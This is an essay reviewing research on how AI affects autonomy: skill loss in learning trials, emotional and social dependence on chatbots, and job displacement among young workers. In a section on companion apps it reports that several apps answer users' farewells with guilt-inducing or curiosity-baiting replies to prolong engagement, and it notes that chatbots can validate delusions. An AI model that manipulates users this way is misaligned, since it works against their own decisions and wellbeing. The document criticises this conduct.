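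The trial compared two ways of organising screening. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm, or whether radiologists become worse at reading scans alone. Still, if reliance on AI were always harmful, screening with AI should have found fewer cancers, not more. The radiologists handed over a defined part of their work to a carefully tested system, which is very different from a student handing a chatbot an exercise meant to teach her something.

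### Failing to learn with AI

Several randomised trials have measured what people can do on their own after working with AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Some had an ordinary chatbot, and others had a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had adults solve fraction problems for about 15 minutes and removed the AI without warning before the last three.

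In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it.

| Trial | People | Unaided test | Result with earlier AI access, compared with none |
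|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 | Mathematics exam | Grades 17% lower with the ordinary chatbot, no detectable loss with the hint version |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | Three fraction problems | 71% solved, compared with 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Quiz on the library | About 50%, compared with 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Knowledge test, the same day | About 64%, compared with 56% |
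| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Knowledge test, a week later | About 54%, compared with 50% |

While Bastani's students still had the ordinary chatbot, their practice grades were 48% higher than those of students without it, so judging by practice work alone, they seemed to be learning more. The developers who used AI were not significantly faster than those who didn't. They were furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

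Liu's first experiment found a larger gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its design exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could meet that cutoff with AI's help. The second experiment selected people before any of them had AI, so its smaller gap is more believable.

The undergraduates may have benefited because they had a different goal. Contractor and Reyes told them that their main task was to learn, tied their pay to performance and gave both groups the same maximum time. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as possible, and Liu's participants earned the same however many problems they solved. Those conditions probably made people more willing to let the AI do the work.

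How people used AI also seems to matter. Four developers who only asked for code and pasted it in scored 39% on average, while seven who asked only about concepts scored 65%. In Liu's second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. The undergraduates who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week.

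But people chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The same problem affects a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an analysis of 10,419 competitive programmers, signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement in some groups but not in others.

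AI can also teach. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people kept some of their improvement immediately after losing access to AI and showed no sign of harm, but the experiment did not test lasting skill.

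Few studies have longer follow-ups. In one 120-person trial that Fan reviews, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied traditionally. Fan concludes that no current study justifies a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the trials are small and the large records of AI use don't measure what people can do without it.

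Newer tools may make the problem worse for programmers. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment from *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) in which 54 students built a website, some with a chatbot and others with an agent that edits code directly. The students who used the agent understood their own code substantially less well. Among them, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so the finished work no longer showed who was skilled.

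### Which skills matter for autonomy

Few sailors can still find their position from the stars, because satellite navigation does it better. Losing this skill doesn't seem to have given them less control over their own lives. A sailor with a satellite receiver still chooses where to go, she can often check her position against the coast, and the people who run the satellites don't care where she goes. She could be in serious trouble if her receiver failed in mid-ocean, but she can reduce that risk by carrying a spare.

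The woman who has taken every hard decision to a chatbot for two years, by contrast, needs the skill she is neglecting so that she can judge whether the chatbot's advice is good and fits what she wants. If she loses that skill, she can't easily tell what she has lost, and a second chatbot won't help much because she would still have to choose between their answers.

Losing a skill seems to threaten autonomy mainly when people need the skill to set their goals or to judge the help they receive. Such skills include planning, reading comprehension, basic numeracy and noticing when they don't understand something. For example, a borrower who can't work out that 2% monthly interest compounds to almost 27% a year depends on whoever describes the loan to her. The danger is greater if her source of help gains from her mistakes or is the only one she has.

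By this standard, the ability to spot polyps or use a particular programming library has little to do with autonomy. A doctor who loses her skill mainly endangers her patients, and a developer's weak grasp of code matters more for employers and for human oversight of AI than for the developer's own autonomy. Some skills also matter to people for their own sake. A sailor who loves navigating by the stars loses something if she forgets how, but if she knowingly gave up the practice, she chose that loss.

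A defender of AI can reply that it also gives people competence they never had. A borrower who was always bad at arithmetic can ask a chatbot what a loan will cost, and may make a better decision as a result. This is a good reply for adults who would not have learned the skill anyway, provided the chatbot is reliable and has no reason to mislead them. It is weaker for children, who have not yet had the chance to learn the skill and so can hardly agree to go without it.

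People may also lose skills without realising it. Maier and colleagues report that the students in Bastani's study did not notice that the ordinary chatbot had made them worse at working without it. But in Contractor and Reyes's trial, the undergraduates who had used AI guessed its effect on their test scores fairly accurately.

There is less evidence about the general skills that matter most for autonomy than about narrow ones. A 2025 survey of 666 people found that frequent users of AI had lower scores for critical thinking, and that the link was statistically accounted for by their greater cognitive offloading. The survey relied largely on self-assessment and, as *When AI performs, what remains?* notes, collected data at only one point in time. The link may instead exist because people who dislike thinking things through use AI more.

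Experiments on self-regulation are a little more informative. Fan describes a trial with 117 people in which those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less. Liu and colleagues also measured how often people gave up on a problem once the AI was taken away. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the better-designed second experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These studies give some reason for concern about persistence and self-monitoring, but they don't show that AI has made people worse at running their lives.

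### Reducing over-reliance and what it costs

An assistant can help people keep practising a skill by leaving some of the work to them. The version of Bastani's tutor that gave hints largely prevented the loss of learning, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now offer learning modes that rely on guiding questions. Maier and colleagues warn that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent, and that students can get the answers from another chatbot instead. Questions alone may also be too little help. Fan reviews a semester-long trial of 329 students in which those who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect.

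Other designs force people to deliberate. Sánchez favours having doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult the AI, though this remedy is untested. In a creativity experiment that Maier and colleagues cite, a model that asked people questions and left the ideas to them preserved the quality of their ideas and their sense of ownership, but they found the work harder. Many users will probably not accept the extra effort if a rival product gives them a finished answer in seconds. Beck's experiment suggests that it also matters where the effort falls, because requiring people to type a correction makes disagreeing with the AI more work and so encourages them to accept its errors.

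Maier and colleagues tested a milder approach with 704 people who practised fractions. The assistant gave only guidance by default, but provided a full answer on request. Between problems, some people saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success on the later unaided test by about half. Offering up to ten points for a correct answer without much help, and only one for a copied answer, had no detectable effect.

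The message takes users little time and leaves them free to ask for whatever they want, so it respects their autonomy better than a refusal does. But it was tested in a single short session, and people might learn to ignore a message they see every day.

Organisations could also run reliance drills, in which they plant errors in the AI's output or switch it off to see how staff cope. Seeing errors may not be enough to improve people's judgement. In Beck's experiment, half the participants saw three wrong figures at the start, and they judged the later ones no better than the other half did. But nobody told them the figures were wrong, whereas a manager running a drill could show staff what they had missed.

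The most direct remedy for deskilling is regular practice without AI, but this can put patients at risk. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% without it. At those rates, doctors doing 100 practice examinations without AI would miss such polyps in about eight more patients than they would with it. Hospitals could avoid this by having doctors practise on recordings, or look first without AI and then again with it, but both would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

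## Emotional and social dependence on chatbots

People can rely on a chatbot for comfort and company as well as for answers. A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when she needs it to manage her feelings and has trouble doing without it. She is socially dependent when she turns to it for help or contact that other people used to provide, which can happen even if she feels nothing for it.

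AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. Singapore Management University reports that Replika claims more than 42 million users and that Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users, more than half of them under 24. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% said they had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps, though only 4% did so daily.

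### How attachment forms

A chatbot answers at three in the morning, will discuss the same subject repeatedly and rarely criticises. Someone who has had a bad day can get a sympathetic reply in seconds, without worrying that she is imposing on a friend. If she feels better afterwards, she has a reason to open the chatbot the next time she is upset, and after some months she may turn to it first.

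People also become attached to chatbots by confiding in them. Confiding in another person is usually associated with higher well-being, partly because the listener tends to confide something in return. A chatbot can't share personal information in this way (Stanford University, 2026). Its replies can sound intimate, so the user may feel closer to it, but she hasn't gained anyone who might ring her or visit her in hospital.

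Many people who describe a chatbot as a companion didn't set out to find one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of this was role-play, in which affectionate language is part of a story.

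### When dependence limits self-rule

Attachment to a chatbot can support autonomy. A man who uses a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with his sister may find it easier to say what he means. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes emotional reliance, which can be harmless, from emotional overreliance, which is compulsive or exclusive, or reduces autonomy.

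Different forms of dependence on chatbots affect different parts of autonomy. A person who keeps talking to a chatbot after deciding to stop has a problem with self-regulation, which is part of competence. If she relies on it to decide how she ought to feel about her marriage, her values may become less authentically her own. If she has let her friendships lapse, she has lost some agency because she has fewer people to turn to for what the chatbot can't give.

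Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by 110 adults, excluding pure role-play. At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm, such as distress or withdrawal from other people, appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. A single instance was enough for a conversation to count towards the 63.2%, and long conversations offer many chances for one. The donors were also volunteers, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is among all users.

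Dependence on a companion also gives its provider power over the user. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, describes similar reactions when updates changed a companion's personality. A human friend can leave too, but a company can change or withdraw thousands of companions at once for commercial reasons, usually without giving users a say.

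### Apps that discourage users from leaving

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to prolong the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps, with a language model playing the user. After four exchanges, the model sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

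*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that five of the six apps used such tactics, and that the tactics significantly increased engagement when the researchers tried them on members of the public. People may have stayed out of politeness, curiosity or annoyance, so this doesn't show that the tactics create attachment. The tactics are still a fairly clear case of manipulation, because the user has already decided to leave and the reply works on her guilt or curiosity instead of giving her a good reason to stay.

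### Trials of warm chatbots and companions

Kirk and colleagues tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people over time. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version about either personal matters or British policy for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

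After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by a similar amount. Psychologists associate this pattern, in which people keep wanting something they like less, with dependence.

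The appeal of a chatbot's warmth fades, so developers who train chatbots on people's immediate approval will tend to overestimate how much warmth people want in the long run. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level of warmth.

Warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the personal conversations may not have done any damage. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the people who discussed personal matters were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were somewhat better off. This comparison is weaker than the others because Kirk and colleagues did not assign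 people at random between the two studies.

They also reported that 23% of people showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that their sadness at parting grew while their liking for the chatbot fell. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions. Giving people a warm version instead added only about one case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the chatbot discussed personal matters. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

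A smaller trial of a companion app found little effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group felt a greater desire for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

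These trials mostly measured what happens when a company or researcher gives a chatbot to people who weren't looking for one. Using a chatbot for ten minutes a day for money is also very different from choosing to use one for several hours a night. In the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. A single case doesn't establish how often such harm happens, but it could be serious for a few vulnerable users without showing up in averages from a general adult population.

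### Relief for lonely and depressed users

The best evidence that chatbots benefit users is that they relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In the paper's week-long study, people felt less lonely each time they used the companion. People also underestimated how much it would help. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief.

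In a survey of student users of Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what these students would have felt without Replika. Zhang and colleagues note that research on chatbots designed specifically for psychological support has found positive outcomes for people with depression or other mental health problems. These findings are weak evidence about companion chatbots, which have no therapeutic aim.

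Short-term relief is compatible with the lack of lasting benefit in the longer trials, just as a painkiller can relieve each headache without making headaches less frequent. Defenders of companion chatbots can fairly argue that an hour of relief each evening is worth having, especially for a housebound person with nobody to call, but this argument is much weaker if that hour replaces time with other people.

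### Studies that follow users for a year

Among the 1,131 Character.AI users in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, heavier use was associated with higher well-being overall. But people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was larger among those who disclosed more about themselves. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, disclosure made no significant difference to the gap.

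Low well-being may also lead people to confide in chatbots. Of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. These users probably had serious troubles before they told a chatbot. People with few close friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and there was no sign that the chatbot made up for their lack of friends.

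Following the same people over time helps a little with separating cause from effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start later relied on them more for companionship and confided in them more. Initial use had no direct link with well-being a year later. But people who were still heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, which was linked to lower well-being. The researchers measured involvement, in-person time and well-being in the same later survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends.

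*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) had a better design for this question, with four surveys over a year. The study included 2,149 adults in four countries, though only 979 completed every survey (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more in this way felt more isolated four months later.

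Loneliness and chatbot use appear to reinforce each other, but the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness depends on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn urge caution, and their study gives firmer support to the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots than to the idea that chatbots make them lonelier.

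### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from existing users is a more direct way to find out what it does to them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices. The table shows the main differences between the groups, in standard deviations.

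| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days rather than one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Feeling of autonomy, two weeks after use resumed | +0.18 | 0.025 |
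| Feeling of competence, two weeks after use resumed | +0.18 | 0.004 |

The effect on loneliness is small. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. According to the paper's abstract, people also spent more time socialising. The average difference was not statistically significant, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. Mood and general well-being did not detectably change.

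The experiment is important because these people mostly weren't using ChatGPT for company. For 84.4% of them, productivity was the most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. But people also talk to each other for practical reasons, such as asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet or a brother for a recipe. If a chatbot answers such questions, a person may see less of other people without choosing to. This is social dependence without emotional attachment, and it could affect far more people than AI companions do.

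When Zhao and colleagues asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 42.3% described little or no change. The benefit was greater for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but no greater for those who used it for more hours a day. This fits the idea that AI slowly changes whom people ask for help, but counts against the simpler idea that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with friends.

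These results warrant caution. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or fourteen, and people who expect a break from technology to improve their social lives may report that it did. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%), although reweighting to account for this gave similar results. Only 442 people answered the later survey, and the gain in autonomy recorded there had not been present at the end of the fourteen days. After adjustment for multiple tests, the gain was right at the threshold of significance. The survey also measured how autonomous people felt, which may differ from how well they govern their own lives.

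### OpenAI's weekly figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a separate 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. Based on more than 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that about 1.2 million people showed signs of heightened attachment and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania.

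These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so it will appear in some conversations on any product with enough users. People in a crisis may also use a chatbot more because they can't sleep or have nobody else to talk to. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, we would need to know how many of the same people would have become ill or attached without it, which the figures don't show.

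The figures also don't show that ChatGPT is harmless. A chatbot that validates a delusion could make an existing illness worse without changing the number of people who are ill. Someone can also be very dependent on a chatbot without writing anything that reveals it. The figures are most useful for showing how many people a company could help or harm by changing how its chatbot responds.

### Whether this is addiction or attachment

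Some researchers think the most severe cases are a form of addiction. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a study, led by Karen Shen, of users' accounts of compulsive chatbot use. According to Neuroscience News, the accounts matched six standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with work or relationships and relapse after attempts to quit. Some people were absorbed in role-play, some were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and others could not stop asking questions. Such accounts show that some people feel they have lost control of their chatbot use, but they can't be used to estimate how many people feel this way.

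Treuer and Incze (2026) propose in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that intense chatbot use could work like a behavioural addiction that contributes to psychosis in vulnerable people. They present this as a viewpoint based on early clinical observations.

Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, who led a review of 12 studies, argue that the evidence does not establish that people are addicted or attached to chatbots in the strict sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the review's criteria. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and is distressed by separation. Addiction requires loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite real harm. Feeling fond of a chatbot,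 or using it often for reassurance, meets neither standard.

The review has its own weaknesses. The records of its original search were lost, it isn't presented as exhaustive, and it covers work only up to 2025. But other work supports its criticism of measurement. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers often adapt questionnaires from social media or smartphone addiction, and that some measures may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who would struggle to work without AI could score as dependent on such a questionnaire without feeling any attachment to the chatbot. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, judged that only six of 22 empirical studies provided even moderately strong evidence.

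The dispute matters to doctors, who need to know whom to treat and how, but it matters less for autonomy, because people can lose some control over their lives without having a disorder. A better test of autonomy is whether a person can stop using a chatbot when she wants to and would still approve of the habit if she saw what it had replaced.

In the deactivation experiment, 81% of the people in the fourteen-day group who reached the final survey had complied fully, for a bonus of $80. This is some evidence that most regular users can stop for two weeks if they have a reason to. But Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who would have found it hardest may not have taken part.

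## Job displacement as a harm to autonomy

An employer's use of AI can limit a person's choices even if she never uses a chatbot. If a translation agency replaces its staff with software, the translators lose their jobs no matter how sensibly they use AI themselves.

### How losing work can limit agency

Most adults need a wage to carry out their plans. It pays the rent and can let someone move to another city, leave a partner or go back to college. Work also gives people bargaining power. A translator who could easily find another job can refuse unpaid overtime, because her employer knows she might leave. If AI halves the number of vacancies in her field, her threat to leave becomes less credible, so she has less control over her working life even though she still has her job. Many people, such as surgeons and crane operators, also use skills at work that they couldn't easily practise elsewhere.

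A first job also leads to later ones. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes how employers use junior posts to test people, train them and choose whom to promote. A graduate who can't get a junior post may therefore miss the senior post she would have had ten years later. Employers can shut out many newcomers this way without dismissing anyone.

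But people without jobs are not always less free. A retired teacher with a good pension decides how to spend nearly all of her time, while a warehouse worker has to work set shifts and follow his manager's orders. If everyone had a comfortable income, many people might have more control over their lives without a job.

This is a good objection to the idea that autonomy requires employment, but its strength depends on the kind of support people get. The teacher's pension is enough to live on, and she can count on it for life, however she chooses to live. Unemployment benefit is usually smaller, lasts for a limited time and requires the recipient to look for work. A universal payment could drop that requirement, but people would still depend on whichever government set its level, and they could no longer pressure that government by striking.

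The teacher also had thirty years in which to become good at something. A 23-year-old who has never found a job hasn't had that chance, and money alone won't provide it, though she might find it in voluntary work or raising children. No country currently pays everyone a comfortable income, so losing a job will usually reduce a person's agency. The size of the reduction depends largely on how soon the person finds comparable work.

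### The task model of automation

Economists often treat a job as a collection of tasks, some of which a machine might do more cheaply than a person. In this model, which owes much to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation affects the demand for workers in three ways. The displacement effect lowers demand, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect raises it, because customers buy more of the cheaper products or spend the savings on something else, which creates work in the tasks people still do. A new technology can also create new tasks for people, such as checking its output.

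Suppose an agency has 100 translators who each finish 10 documents a week. It buys an AI system that writes first drafts, and each translator can now finish 15. Each document takes a third less labour, so the agency cuts its price by a third. The number of translators it needs then depends on how many more documents its customers order.

| Documents ordered per week | Increase in orders | Translators needed |
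|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 67 |
| 1,200 | 20% | 80 |
| 1,500 | 50% | 100 |
| 1,800 | 80% | 120 |

The productivity gain is the same in every row, but employment rises only if orders grow by more than 50%. More generally, let g be the new output per worker divided by the old (here 1.5), and let ε be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly orders respond to price. If ε is constant and the price falls in line with the labour each document needs, then:

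new employment / old employment = g^(ε − 1)

Employment rises if the elasticity ε is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1. In the example, employment is 120 jobs at an elasticity of about 1.45 and 80 jobs at about 0.45.

The example assumes that every document still needs a translator. If the software could do the whole job, extra orders would not create work for translators.

### Expert and novice tasks

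The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when automation removes an occupation's easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. When automation removes the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, and the added competition tends to lower wages. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the predicted effects for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

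| Tasks automated | Productivity | Average expertise needed | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Rises | Falls | Rises | Flat or lower |
| Novice | Rises | Rises | Flat or lower | Rise |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on about four decades of changes in American occupations. They found that automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed novice tasks, and lowered wages and increased employment where it removed expert ones. The number of accounting clerks fell, for example, while their pay rose.

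Each kind of automation therefore increases some people's agency and reduces other people's. Satellite navigation lets people drive taxis without first learning the streets. That gives newcomers another way to earn a living, but it makes experienced drivers easier to replace. If AI mainly does the work that firms used to give to beginners, experienced workers may do well while graduates struggle to gain experience.

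### How researchers measure exposure

Most researchers can't see which employers use AI, so they compare occupations by their exposure to it. One common index, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. Meng and Chen explain that a task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need additional software. A job with ten equally important tasks would score 0.5 if the model could do this alone for four of them and with additional software for another two.

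An index from Anthropic also accounts for actual use. It includes a task only if people use Claude for it at work often enough, with full weight if Claude does the task and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. The index relies on Eloundou's judgements about which tasks are feasible, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. An exposed worker might lose her job, or she might get more done and earn more, so these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

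### Overall employment in Denmark and the United States

The most detailed evidence that AI has had little effect on employment so far comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared before and after ChatGPT appeared.

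They found no effect on average earnings or hours, and could rule out one larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff at the same rates as others.

Work itself had changed more. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the technology had taken on new tasks because of it, such as reviewing AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. AI may have given this small group more options, though more ambitious people may also be quicker to try a chatbot.

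These results are precise, but they only run to December 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. The method could also miss harm that spreads beyond the firms using AI. If an agency with AI takes customers from one without it, the job cuts may happen at the second agency.

American studies of the whole workforce mostly agree with the Danish one. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, Bharat Chandar found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings in exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment. The Budget Lab at Yale University examined the mix of occupations over the 33 months after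 ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the most vulnerable occupations' share of employment, but Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a broadly stable labour market.

### Freelancers

Freelance markets reacted sooner, perhaps because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. Bengio and colleagues report that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand fell sharply for freelance skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, but rose by 24% for machine-learning programming.

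This fits the task model, since AI replaced some work and created demand for other work. But the people who lost translation contracts probably weren't the ones who gained programming contracts. Freelancers also often work for several clients and through several platforms, so a fall on one platform doesn't show how much total income they lost.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

An average for the whole workforce can hide a large effect on a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as the loss of a big customer. Employment of more experienced workers in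 exposed occupations remained stable.

The researchers published newer figures in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. By June 2026, employment of young people in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. A 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for instance, this gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen from 100 to about 89.

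Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and there was little sign of a gap in pay. The employment gap was concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge that can be learned from textbooks, while experienced people gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice.

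This is close to what we would expect if AI were doing beginners' work. Bengio and colleagues cite a British study with similar results, in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring after ChatGPT's release, particularly for junior positions. But these studies measure exposure to AI rather than use of it, so the researchers don't know whether the firms that cut back on juniors were the ones using AI.

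### Data from 2026

Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in public American data by comparing young and older workers on how employment in exposed jobs had changed relative to other jobs. In official records up to the end of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by about 9% in others. After subtracting the much smaller relative change among people aged 35 to 44, they found a relative decline of about 16% for the younger group.

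Current Population Survey data up to September 2026 show a relative decline of about 12% in the employment of young people in exposed occupations, although their employment had barely changed in absolute terms. The estimate shrinks to about 2%, which could easily be due to chance, when each combination of occupation, state and month is given equal weight. The decline among young workers therefore appears in more than one source, but its size is uncertain.

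*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no sudden rise in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates usually have the most trouble finding work. Their unemployment rate was not significantly higher than in previous summers, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

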